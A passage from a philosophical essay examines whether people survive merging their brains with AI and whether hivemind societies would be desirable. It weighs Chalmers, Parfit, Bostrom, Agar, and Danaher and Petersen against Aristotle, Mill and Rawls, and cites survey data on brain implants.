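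This also limits Schneider's test. A chip that exactly copies the tissue's effects on the rest of the brain will leave the patient reporting no change, whatever has happened to her experience. The test can detect a chip that works badly, but unless Chalmers's assumption is true, it can't show that a chip that works perfectly preserves her experience.

A related argument concerns whether silicon would produce the same kind of experience as neurons. Chalmers imagines a silicon backup for at most a tenth of his brain, and a switch that moves control between the neurons and the chips. If the two produced different experiences of colour, an apple he was staring at could change from red to blue and back as someone flipped the switch, without his noticing. He finds this harder to believe than Joe's case, but the argument depends on a similar trust in introspection.

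Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion does not fully cover Merge. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle Chalmers defends could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation, in which case no chip could replace them. Merge is also supposed to change how the brain works, so the upgraded brain would not share the old one's organisation. A patternist could reasonably reply that if plain replacement leaves silicon conscious, there is little reason to expect an upgrade to extinguish that consciousness, but this is a guess about a mind unlike any that exists.

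### Deciding without knowing

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", which in practice means using chips to supplement healthy brain tissue and not to replace it. Under this advice, an implant that leaves the brain intact would usually be acceptable, though they warn that even additions could change someone too much. They also want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, much as many clinics have patients see a counsellor before genetic testing.

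But uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, hopes for 1,000 in the cloud, and values each year equally. Merging has the higher expected value if her chance of surviving it is above 40/1,000, or 4%. For Jake, with his tumour, even a very small chance might be enough.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar answers this in *Humanity's End* (2010) with an argument he calls Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager about God and Searle's doubts that a computer can think. Agar argues that by the time anyone can upload a mind, medicine will probably also be keeping biological people healthy for much longer. If staying biological gave the woman 500 years, she would need a better than even chance of surviving the merger to make it worth the risk. The figures are invented, but the gamble looks worse for anyone who is not already dying as ordinary medicine improves.

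### Parfit: identity is not what matters

Parfit would reject the claim that the customer gets nothing from Merge if she no longer exists. He was a reductionist about persons, which means he thought a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact behind them. Once someone knows exactly which connections hold at the fiftieth operation, asking whether the result is still her may be an empty question, like asking whether a club that re-forms years later under the same name and rules is the same club.

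Parfit's best-known case involves fission. He imagines that he is one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his two brothers' brains, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. He assumes that either half can sustain his whole mental life. That is doubtful, though some people do live with only one working hemisphere. Two people wake up, each with his character and what seem to be memories of his life.

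If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that Parfit had survived too. If both survive, he can't be both of the resulting people, because they are two different people, and nothing favours one over the other. So it seems he is neither. Yet his relation to each is the same as if the other had died, and it would be strange to count a second success as a death. Parfit concluded that a person can have everything worth having in survival without identity. He thought that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter, and that any cause of them would do, including a machine.

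On this view, Jake is wrong to despair. Parfit discussed a very similar case, in which a man with a failing heart talks to his healthy replica on Mars. He held that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted he found this hard to believe fully. He also thought this view weakened the reasons for favouring oneself over other people, an argument that some defenders of hivemind societies have taken up.

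Fission doesn't show that the brain is unimportant, because each of the two survivors has half of the original brain. A brain theorist can therefore agree that identity is not what matters and hold that what matters is having enough of the living brain. To extend his view to chips, Parfit needs the separate claim that psychological continuity matters whatever its cause, and someone who fears becoming a zombie has good reason to resist that claim.

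Another question is how much of the original person has to be left. Continuity requires only that each stage closely resemble the next. If each of the hundred operations preserves 99% of what remains of the woman's memories and traits, about 37% is left at the end. If each preserves 95%, less than 1% is left. Both outcomes satisfy continuity, but Parfit thought that direct connections matter too, so he could say that the second is much worse. But he gives no figure below which she has no reason to look forward to the outcome, and a merger that multiplied her intelligence millions of times might leave very little of her.

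### What a survivor might lose

Agar has another objection, which would hold even if the woman were certain to survive. In *Humanity's End*, he argues against radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that experiences and ways of living that humans are right to value may have no value for radically enhanced beings. A person deciding now whether to be enhanced decides for human reasons, and she may have reason not to become someone to whom her present life means nothing.

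If a mother's mind were sped up a thousand times, a ten-minute bedtime story would last about a week for her. She might still wish her child well, but it is hard to see how she could enjoy reading to him.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom deals with much the same worry as Agar's book, which came out two years later. He calls someone posthuman if she far exceeds the present human maximum in at least one general capacity: staying healthy, thinking, or feeling and enjoying. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people alive today there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them.

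Bostrom's main reply is to compare becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental capacities than she had as an infant and has lost a few, such as the ability to learn a language without an accent. Hardly anyone thinks it was bad for her to grow up. Bostrom says that if people normally matured into posthumans, they would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. He also rejects the claim that human culture would become worthless to posthumans, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. Posthumans could also make new art and take on harder problems.

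Growing up is an imperfect comparison because an infant has no career, marriage or considered view of what makes life worthwhile, so she has less to betray. Her contentment as an adult doesn't settle the question either, because a person can also be content after brainwashing. Bostrom's own description of a good transformation partly supports Agar. While the person's abilities are still within the human range, he stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with his old friends and finds new friends who discuss more serious things. Bostrom counts this as an improvement, though the old friends might not.

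Bostrom accepts that attachments matter. He thinks the case that someone remains the same person is strongest when the changes are gradual, she freely chooses each step, and they add to her old capacities without sacrificing any. She should also still be able to use those old capacities from time to time, keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and see the change as part of her life story. He doesn't think all of these conditions are necessary. He also allows that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man if his deepest commitment is to his wife and she doesn't want him to do it.

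A slow enhancement that met these conditions would avoid much of Agar's objection. A complete merger with AI probably could not meet them, because someone who thinks at machine speed would find it hard to stay friends with anyone who doesn't.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans said they would refuse a brain implant, even though it is a modest form of merging with machines. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, draws on a 2021 survey of 10,260 US adults. The survey asked whether it would be good or bad for society if many people had chips put in their brains "to more quickly and accurately process information". It would be a bad idea according to 56%, and a good idea according to 13%, while 31% were not sure. For themselves, 78% would not want such an implant and 20% would. When offered two statements, 63% chose the one that the idea "is meddling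 with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", and 35% chose the one that humans are always trying to better themselves and "this is no different".

The purpose of the implant made an enormous difference:

| Use of the implant | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing increased movement in people who are paralysed | 77% | 8% |
| Translating thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |

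The wording of survey questions also matters. An off switch would make widespread use of brain implants "more acceptable" to 59% of Americans, but some of them might still refuse one. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported in Fortune that six in ten would consider an implant they could turn on and off. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) found that 32% would want a chip and 66% would not. That question described the chip as giving a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", so the lower figure in 2021 need not mean that opinion had hardened.

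Newer polls are less informative. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reported a YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories in which 20% of respondents would consider having a chip implanted in their brain (25% of men and 15% of women). As she reports it, the question was about a commercially available chip and didn't specify enhancement, so some respondents may have had medical uses in mind. In a survey of 500 US consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 39% were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, but only with devices that need no surgery (EconoTimes, *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*, November 2026).

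These figures don't help answer Schneider's question of whether a person survives a merger. The respondents were also judging something they could not try, and only 5% of those Pew surveyed had heard a lot about it. Even on familiar subjects, people's stated wishes can change with how a question is framed. Bostrom cites a survey in which 27% said they would like to live to 100 or older, yet 64% said later in the same survey that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol.

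Opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. At TED in 2026, D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would resist brain chips for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (quoted in SoylentNews (2026)). Schneider called the idea that humans must merge with AI to survive "very twisted". But six in ten of Pew's respondents expected most people to feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread. Many of those who said no in 2021 could end up with an implant while still thinking it's a bad idea.

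## The case for a hivemind society

Danaher and Petersen ask whether anyone should agree to join a collective like the Borg if it came to Earth and asked each person's permission before absorbing them. They intend this as a stand-in for the more practical question of whether people should welcome or resist technology that draws their minds together. They say they will focus on narrow hiveminds, whose members stop being individuals, because these differ most from present life. But several of their replies to objections work only for broad hiveminds, whose members remain individuals.

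They offer the argument tentatively. Danaher's blog post *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (2020) calls the paper "a bit out of leftfield" and invites other philosophers to criticise or even ridicule it.

### The openness argument

Danaher and Petersen begin with an argument that hiveminds deserve consideration at all. With its application to individualism written out as separate steps, it goes like this:

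1. If moral norms vary greatly between periods and cultures, people should be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
2. Moral norms do vary greatly between periods and cultures.
3. So people should be open to the possibility that their own norms are wrong, and to experimenting with others.
4. Individualism, which makes individual persons the main objects of moral concern, is one of the norms of present-day Western liberal societies.
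5. So people in those societies should be open to alternatives to individualism.

They point out, as evidence of moral change, that a white European man of the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture and thought women should not have the same legal rights as men. They cite the historians J. B. Schneewind and Larry Siedentop to show that individualism is also a product of its time. Schneewind traces its slow growth over several centuries of European thought, and Siedentop describes early Greek societies that put the family and the state first.

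The argument would support any unfamiliar ideal equally well. If we replaced individualism with equality before the law in step 4, the conclusion would be that people should be open to a hereditary caste system. Danaher and Petersen recognize this danger and warn against being too open-minded, so they propose judging hiveminds by values with a long history, such as intimacy, impartiality and meaning. This is sensible, but the case for hiveminds in particular then depends entirely on those values.

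Their examples of moral change also fit individualism fairly well. Abolishing slavery, ending legal torture and giving women equal rights all strengthened the claims of individuals against the groups that ruled them. Someone who extrapolated from this record would expect morality to become more individualist. The record still shows that confident people can be badly wrong, which is enough for the argument, but it gives no special reason to think they are wrong about the importance of individuals.

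People can also be open to a possibility without being willing to experiment with it. For example, a person can doubt her opposition to capital punishment and still not want her country to try it for a few years. Experimenting is more reasonable when people can stop, and Danaher and Petersen recommend trying moderate degrees of merging before anything irreversible.

Danaher and Petersen also argue that people could move toward a hivemind in small steps, each justified by values they already hold, even if the result is radically different from how they live now. People already use phones to share what they see and think. Danaher and Petersen imagine a small button on the skull that lets a woman silently tell her husband she needs to leave a party. A later version lets a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and eventually people share emotions too.

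Reaching a hivemind through small steps makes it seem less alien, but doesn't show that it is good. A worker may find each extra weekly hour at the office worth the pay, yet end up with no free evenings. The steps may also change the people who take them. If each new device makes its users care less about privacy, they will approve the next one by a standard they would once have rejected.

Danaher and Petersen set a fairly low bar for calling a hivemind society desirable. It must secure some important goods and make up for significant losses. It need not preserve every good thing about present life, because no way of life does that. A devoted parent may give up some success at work, for example, but this doesn't make parenthood undesirable. The test is fair, but their four main arguments are mostly about the gains, so they don't establish that the gains would be large enough to make up for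 the losses.

### Intimacy

Many people think closeness to another person is central to a good life. Danaher and Petersen argue that separate minds prevent people from fully achieving either Aristotle's ideal of friendship or the ideal of romantic love. They quote the sociologist Ernest Becker, who wrote that for most people even sex is "simply a joining of exteriors". Partners who could feel each other's sensations and emotions would no longer have to guess at them.

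The idea has some support outside philosophy. Religion Dispatches' *A Meeting of Minds… and Computers* describes language as a way to escape mental isolation and music as a way to share emotional experience. It suggests that a network of nervous systems could take this further and enrich human life. It also raises the concern that companies which already use "like" buttons to keep people hooked would have far more power with direct access to their brains.

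Danaher and Petersen raise the obvious objection that intimacy may require two separate people. They reply that people in a hivemind might keep some sense of individuality, though the feeling of merger would dominate it. This answers the objection only for the broad hivemind. For the narrow one, they question whether intimacy requires separateness at all. They argue that people who want to be intimate try to get behind the other person's mask, and that nothing in the "inner logic of intimacy" stops this from ending in complete merger.

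That reply is much less convincing. A woman who tries to get behind her husband's mask wants to know him, and after a complete merger he no longer exists as a separate person for her to know. Even if people have wanted more closeness at every level reached so far, it doesn't follow that they want it without limit, just as someone who keeps moving closer to a fire doesn't want to end up in it. If closeness is a relation between people, it can increase as long as there are at least two of them, but the narrow hivemind has only one.

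### Solving problems together

In *Graph Minds*, Rao notices that people like the idea of losing their individuality in dancing, praying or feeling together, but find thinking together sinister. He can't recall one mainstream story that shows advanced collective thinking in a good light. Danaher and Petersen's argument from achievement defends merging to think together.

Some philosophers think that achieving a difficult goal, other than by luck, is good in itself. Others think it is good only if the goal was worthwhile. Danaher and Petersen argue that, on either view, people achieve most of what they value by pooling their abilities. They claim that an untrained chimpanzee left in the wild will always outlive an untrained human, because humans depend on tools and techniques that others have worked out. Pooling also seems to be growing more important. Each advance in research now takes more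 effort, and some scientific papers need so many specialists that nobody understands the whole paper, a situation the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "distributed comprehension". Danaher and Petersen infer that people will need more rational unity to keep solving problems, perhaps enough to form a hivemind.

Danaher and Petersen argue that it is much more important for somebody to cure cancer than for any particular person to do it. This is their answer to the possible objection that achievements matter only when individual people achieve them. It applies to both the narrow and the broad hivemind, since a patient benefits from a drug whoever discovers it. But the discoverer could equally be a large research team or an AI system, so the argument favours merging only if merged minds would do the work better.

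A hivemind might not judge better than a group of separate people. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they first merge into one mind that is no more accurate than each of them was, that mind is right 60% of the time. A merged mind could avoid this by having its parts gather evidence separately and then combining what they found, which might work even better than a vote. But the parts would have to stay somewhat independent to do this, so this is an argument for loose hiveminds more than for complete ones.

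Danaher and Petersen also say that the members of a hivemind might keep enough individuality to enjoy their successes, but this is possible only for hiveminds in the broad sense. For hiveminds in the narrow sense, they argue that the satisfaction of solving a problem is good whoever feels it, including a collective mind. An individualist would deny this, and Danaher and Petersen admit to a "nagging suspicion" that individualism is built into the idea of achievement and is hard to dismiss.

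### Impartiality, and Buddhists who deny the self

Danaher and Petersen's most direct attack on individualism starts from impartiality, which most moral theories treat as important. They argue that people favour themselves because each sees the world from inside a separate self. Parfit said that when he became a reductionist about persons, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared" and he could live in the open air. Buddhists made similar claims long before him, and the philosopher Monima Chadha reports that the Abhidharma tradition blames attachment to the self for faults including greed, pride and jealousy. If believing that selves are separate makes people selfish, a hivemind could remove the separation as well as the belief.

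They concede that individualism also encourages virtues, including courage, charity and a sense of responsibility. They therefore claim only that some good ways of living conflict with individualism, and accept that a person content with it can live well too. Another objection is that people can't easily stop feeling like separate selves. They reply by pointing to Parfit, the many Buddhists who say there is no self, and the philosopher Galen Strawson, who describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves in one body.

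But what people say about the self may be a poor guide to how they feel and act. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, along with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. They expected the monastics, whose religion teaches that there is no lasting self, to fear death less and be more generous.

The monastics accepted the teaching. When the researchers asked how similar they would be in five years to their present selves, on a scale from 0 to 100, all of them answered zero. And 95% said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same anyway.

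The researchers then asked people to imagine that they had a disease that would kill them in six months, and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The extra life it would give the stranger ranged from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine whatever the stranger's gain |
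|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not tested |
| Indian Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics said they had no self, but they were the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up the medicine. Thirty Buddhist scholars said a good Buddhist should rate this fear at 2.23. Outside the monasteries, belief in a core self made little visible difference to the fear. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese doubted that such a self exists far more than Americans did, but feared losing it about as much.

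Nichols and colleagues suspect that remembering the past and imagining the future sustain a sense of self even in people who sincerely reject the idea of one. Some Buddhist philosophers say much the same, and think that only prolonged meditation can remove the feeling. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the results don't show what advanced practice would do. The medicine was also hypothetical, and some monastics may have thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's.

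The study is still evidence against the idea that changing people's beliefs about the self will make them generous. It is weaker evidence against brain links, which might change the feeling of being a separate self as well as the belief. But it undercuts the argument that Buddhists who profess the doctrine prove people can easily shed individualism.

If a working link joined everyone into one narrow hivemind, it would look after its parts for the same reason a woman bandages her own hand, which nobody calls generous. Altruism would be impossible because there would be nobody else to help. Danaher and Petersen call this altruism in a perfected form, but it seems closer to enlightened self-interest.

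A broad hivemind leaves room for altruism because its members are still distinct. Feeling another member's headache would give them a strong motive to cure it. But unless the hivemind included everyone, members might care even less about outsiders, whose headaches they couldn't feel. Similarly, people in a united nation can treat one another well and still treat foreigners terribly.

### Meaning without a self

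One objection to a hivemind society is that dissolving into a collective would make life pointless, because no individual would be left to live a meaningful one. Danaher and Petersen answer with an argument by the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan about people as they are now. In *The No-Self View and the Meaning of Life*, Le Bihan starts by assuming that selves don't exist. On his view, what people call a self is a collection of thoughts and feelings spread out in time, with nothing further that owns them or binds them together.

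Le Bihan then considers the main theories of what makes a life meaningful. Some philosophers say it takes satisfaction, others the pursuit of something objectively valuable, such as truth or beauty, and others both. Le Bihan argues that a collection of experiences can include satisfaction and can pursue truth, so life can be meaningful "even though no one is sitting in the driving seat". He thinks even a theory on which God gives each life its purpose could still be true, and only theories that depend on an immortal soul would have to be rejected.

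Danaher and Petersen infer that a collective mind could meet the same conditions. This may be their best reply in defense of the narrow hivemind, because it doesn't require any member to survive as an individual. But if Le Bihan is right, ordinary lives are already meaningful without a self, so his argument removes an objection to joining a hivemind but gives no reason to join one.

Danaher and Petersen draw on Robert Nozick to support the case for a hivemind society. Nozick thought that people worry about meaning when they notice their limits, above all death, and find it by connecting with something beyond those limits. A person could connect with something that stays outside her, such as a cause, or become part of a larger whole. Danaher and Petersen say that Nozick thought joining a larger whole was especially conducive to meaning. Nozick is more tentative in the 1989 passage that Le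 Bihan quotes, where "an enlarged identity" appears only in a bracketed question.

A member of a broad hivemind could find meaning in belonging to it, much as a violinist may in an orchestra. A narrow hivemind would have no separate members left to belong, though the whole might have a meaningful life. It would still have limits, and even a mind made of a billion people could feel small compared with the galaxy.

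Le Bihan suggests that one could also go beyond one's limits by ceasing to perceive a boundary between the self and the world. Meditation is a more traditional way to do this than surgery. He finds the idea close to Buddhism, but as far as he knows, the phrase "meaning of life" does not occur in Buddhist literature. Buddhists may think that life is worth living without thinking that it has a meaning, just as a contented stamp collector's life might be worth living without having one.

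### Outliving the body

Finally, Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind could give people longer, perhaps endless, lives. They point out that companies outlive their founders, and say that people fully integrated into a collective could share its lifespan.

A founder may be glad that her company will continue, but she still dies. When they discuss consent, Danaher and Petersen themselves compare joining a narrow hivemind to suicide, because both involve the death of the self, although parts of the person's experience would continue in the hivemind. If joining is like dying, it is hard to see it as a way to live longer. They could appeal to Parfit's view that what matters is the continuation of a person's memories and character, not the person's identity. The hivemind would then have to preserve them in some recognisable form, which a company doesn't do for its founder.

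The British scientist J. D. Bernal had described something closer to this in his 1929 book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He imagined that after people had spent 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, surgeons would move their brains into rigid cylinders and connect them to artificial senses and limbs. He reasoned that once a nerve could be joined to an electrical device, it could also be joined to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or radio. Several minds might gradually become one "compound brain".

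Each brain in the compound would still die after perhaps 300 or 1,000 years, but its memories and feelings would first pass "almost completely" into the common stock, and new brains would replace old ones. Bernal thought that feelings would at last truly pass between people, and that each mind would still keep "a certain individuality" because the connections within a brain would be denser than those between brains. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, this is a broad hivemind. Bernal was more confident about the future than they are, and gave his whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

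Readers have disagreed about how much individuality would survive in the future Bernal describes. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice of his book, described a future in which science had abolished man's separate individuality. Popowich (2021), in *Compound Brain or General Intellect?*, complains instead that Bernal carries the isolated individual of liberal thought into a future that was supposed to overcome isolation. Bernal's text partly supports both readings. He insists that individual development would continue, but he also expects a hierarchy in which some members matter more than others and some minds have the job of keeping others working.

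Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* appeared the following year. Its chapter *The Last Men* describes the final human species, a million million people living on Neptune. Their designers wanted a higher kind of mind but couldn't safely make one brain heavy enough, so they linked small groups of differently specialised brains by telepathy. Sometimes these brains become mere points in a network that supports a single mind. The rest of the time, people have their own houses, gardens and friends.

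Stapledon presented only some of these minds as a blessing. The racial mind of his Martians fails to rise above the minds of individual Martians. Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* recounts that, earlier in the novel, enormous artificial brains enslave the humans who came before them. Even on Neptune, some astronauts return from a terrible voyage and refuse to join the mental life of the race. The narrator pities them, as if they were ill, for clinging to "the sweets of individual life".

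The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held a religious version of this hope. He expected human minds to converge on what he called the Omega Point, and believed that union would make persons more fully themselves. Like Bernal, he hoped that people could join their minds and remain individuals.

### Two partners and a link

A link that lasts longer or goes deeper can provide some of the goods that Danaher and Petersen describe without the others. Suppose Anna and Ben get a device that lets each feel the other's bodily sensations but not the other's thoughts.

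Anna and Ben first switch it on for an hour. Anna tastes Ben's coffee and feels the ache in his bad knee. This is a new kind of closeness, and she may be more sympathetic about his knee afterwards. But they solve no problem they couldn't have solved before. They score high on phenomenological unity for that hour, but they are not a hivemind even in the broad sense, because that requires a further agent and none has appeared.

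They then leave it on for a year. If Ben has a migraine on four days a month, Anna has 48 days of migraine that year. She now has her own reason to care how much he sleeps and drinks, and he has the same reason to care about her habits. Each tastes both dinners, so their meals are no longer fully separate. Sharing sensations pushes them to share plans too, and by the end of the year they may act as one agent far more than most couples do. They could then be a hivemind in the broad sense.

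The gain in intimacy is less certain. Ben no longer has to tell Anna when he is in pain, which saves him from being misunderstood, but telling her used to be a way of trusting her. The link also has not made them impartial. They may treat each other's pain equally but have less patience than before for a neighbour's.

Finally, they make the link permanent. They still have separate memories and opinions, and they can still argue, so they are not a hivemind in the narrow sense. The link also doesn't help either of them outlive the body, because if Ben dies, Anna may feel him die, but none of his memories pass to her. To get what Bernal promised, they would have to share memories too. To become a hivemind in the narrow sense, they would have to share beliefs, desires and decisions so completely that nobody could separate them again, and then neither Anna nor Ben would still exist to enjoy being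 close to the other.

Danaher and Petersen recommend moderate trials like the hour and the year, but Anna and Ben can learn only a limited amount from them. A note in Danaher and Nyholm's debate *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021) raises the possibility that mind fusion is a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that people can't rationally evaluate before they have had it. After a year, the couple would have learned a lot about sharing sensations but much less about sharing beliefs and desires. The link would also have changed them by the time they decided whether to go further.

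## The case that a hive loses what matters about individuals

People worried that a community could be too closely joined long before brain interfaces existed. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that citizens hold wives, children and property in common, so that everyone calls the same things "mine" at the same time. Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that so much unity would destroy the city. Some of his and later philosophers' objections apply only to a narrow hivemind, whose members have dissolved into the whole, while others apply mainly to a broad one, whose members still exist and can be made worse off.

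### Aristotle on too much unity

Aristotle argued that a city is by nature a plurality. As it becomes more unified, it turns into something like a family, then something like one person, and stops being a city. He concluded that people should not seek the greatest unity even if they could reach it.

So far this shows only that a narrow hivemind would not be a city. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is no longer a caterpillar, but it may be no worse off. To show that the change would be bad, Aristotle added that a thing's good is whatever preserves it. That may be true of the city, but the people in it might be better off as something else. Danaher and Petersen could therefore accept the whole argument and still say that a narrow hivemind would be a different kind of thing, and a good one.

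Aristotle also argued that if self-sufficiency is good, less unity is better than more. A family can meet more of its needs than one person can, and a city more than a family, partly because a city brings together different kinds of people. But this is an objection to sameness, and the parts of a merged mind could still do different jobs, as the regions of a single brain do. A merged mind with a thousand bodies could have some of them farm while others practised surgery.

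His objection about children is harder to answer. He noticed that "all the citizens call a boy 'my son'" could mean that each of them does, or only that the group does collectively. He thought it would be true only collectively under Plato's scheme, and that people take least care of what belongs to everybody. Each citizen would have a thousand sons and would leave their care to somebody else. Affection would be as faint as a little sweet wine in a great deal of water.

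A brain link might make the claim true of each citizen. If every adult felt a baby's hunger, every adult would have a reason to feed the baby. But Aristotle also observed that a household with many attendants is often worse served than one with few, because each expects another to do the work. A thousand adults who felt the same hunger could all wait for someone else to feed the baby, and they would have a thousand babies' hunger to attend to. This objection applies only to broad hiveminds, since a narrow one would contain only one agent.

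Aristotle's best point is that a city might survive too much unity and still be worse for it, like a harmony reduced to unison. This leaves room for a good deal of sharing. Aristotle himself recommended that people own property privately and let their friends use it, as the Spartans used one another's horses and dogs. The equivalent in a hivemind would be thoughts that belong to one member and that others may consult with her permission.

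These objections don't depend on modern individualism. Aristotle defended slavery, and he criticised Plato's scheme mostly for the harm it would do to the city and to the ties between citizens, without appealing to individual rights. Danaher and Petersen trace much of the resistance to hiveminds to an individualist outlook that is only a few centuries old, but someone could give up that outlook and still agree with Aristotle that a community needs different people in it.

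### Mill on choosing a life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended individuality for its own sake. He thought people develop judgement, feeling and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. In his view, someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs no ability except an ape's ability to imitate.

Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. He thought that exchanging human beings for them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are like as well as what they get done. This counters Danaher and Petersen's argument that it matters far more that somebody cures cancer than who does it. Mill could agree about cancer, but a woman whose collective picked her career, her friends and her opinions would be missing something even if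 it picked well.

In a narrow hivemind, no such woman would exist. The whole might develop a strong character by making choices, which would count in its favour by Mill's standard. In a broad hivemind, she would still exist, but some of her wishes would have started in other people's heads. Mill thought that someone without desires of his own has no more character than a steam-engine. But he allowed that desires can have outside sources and still be a person's own, if they express his nature as he has developed it. A member who received a wish through the link could still make it hers by thinking it over, provided the link left her enough time and privacy.

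His other argument is about how individuals benefit everyone else. Only a few people's experiments improve on established practice, and nobody can tell beforehand whose will. He wrote that liberty is the one unfailing source of improvement because it gives a society as many possible independent centres of improvement as it has individuals.

Independence makes it more likely that someone will try an unusual idea. Suppose 500 farmers each have a 1% chance, independently, of thinking that an odd new method is worth trying. The chance that at least one of them tries it is more than 99%. If the 500 instead decide together and follow the majority, they will almost never try it. A sensible hivemind could set aside a few of its bodies to test ideas that most of it thought silly, as companies pay for speculative research. But unlike Mill's eccentrics, those bodies would need the approval of the whole,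 which could stop a trial as soon as it became embarrassing.

Mill's historical evidence is much weaker than this. He credited Europe's progress to its diversity and claimed that China had stood still for thousands of years because it had made its people all alike. His account of China ignores much invention and upheaval there. His warning that people who have lived without diversity for a while soon become unable to conceive of it is more plausible. If he was right, a society that drifted into a hivemind might not notice what it had lost.

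But Mill is hard to cite in support of a ban on hiveminds. He wanted "different experiments of living", so that people could find out in practice what each way of life was worth. A few hundred volunteers who linked their brains would be running such an experiment, and a world with some hiveminds would be more varied than a world with none. Danaher and Petersen claim only that a hivemind society is one desirable future among several, and Mill's argument from diversity doesn't contradict that. It does count against a single hivemind that absorbs everybody, or one that keeps growing until it does.

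### The separateness of persons

A woman who has a tooth drilled suffers now to have less pain later. This seems fair because the person who suffers is the one who benefits. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total welfare, extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society. It would allow some people to suffer whenever others gained more, as if everyone were parts of a single person. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* summarises this as the charge that utilitarians treat people as one "metasubject". Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He denied that any social entity bears a sacrifice for its own good. There are only different people with their own lives, and using one of them for the others' benefit benefits only the others.

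Both philosophers were describing human societies as they are. A narrow hivemind would be the kind of entity that Nozick said does not exist. If it burned one of its hands to save the rest of its bodies, the same mind would suffer the harm and enjoy the benefit, as with the tooth. The separateness of persons would be no objection to this, because the hivemind would contain no separate persons.

Rawls and Nozick wrote about how separate persons may be treated. That doesn't imply that there ought to be more of them, just as a person's duty to keep her promises gives her no reason to make extra ones. Anyone who thinks a world without separate persons would be worse for lacking them needs another argument, such as Mill's.

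The objection does apply to the moment of joining. The people who enter a narrow hivemind are separate until they dissolve into it, and if they then cease to exist, the good that follows belongs to something else. The hivemind's later well-being can't justify absorbing someone, just as an heir's happiness can't justify killing his aunt. The justification has to be something the person herself gains or agrees to.

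A broad hivemind is more complicated because it contains separate people as well as a further agent that might have its own interests. Suppose Clara, one of ten members, does a painful job that benefits them all. If the members share only plans, she alone feels the pain, and Rawls's objection applies just as it would in a factory. If they share every sensation equally, all ten feel the pain, so the complaint on Clara's behalf mostly disappears. But if the job kills her, the others lose a companion and perhaps feel her die, while she loses the rest of her life.

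Derek Parfit thought the separateness of persons was less important than Rawls supposed, even for people whose brains aren't linked. Danaher explains on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that Parfit regarded separateness as a shallow fact about people. A woman's future self in 20 years may have different beliefs, values and personality, and may resemble a stranger down the street more than she expects. If the line between her and the stranger is partly a convention, it seems less important which of them bears a burden.

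Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that Parfit was wrong to draw this conclusion about morality from his view of identity. Parfit's own account of survival suggests one reason for doubt. He holds that what matters is a chain of connected memories, intentions and traits. The woman today has many such connections to herself in 20 years and almost none to the stranger, however similar they are. So even on Parfit's theory, the boundary between two ordinary people is fairly sharp. A brain link would blur that boundary by creating direct connections between them. His account might then describe hiveminds better than it describes the people he was writing about.

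### One body, one plan

Korsgaard argued in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit, that a person's unity has a practical basis and doesn't need a deep metaphysical one. On her account, a person is one agent because he has to act and has only one body to act with. If the two halves of his brain couldn't agree on what to do and each sent its own orders to his limbs, neither would get anything done. In one reported case, a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain shoved his wife away with one arm while trying to hug her with the other.

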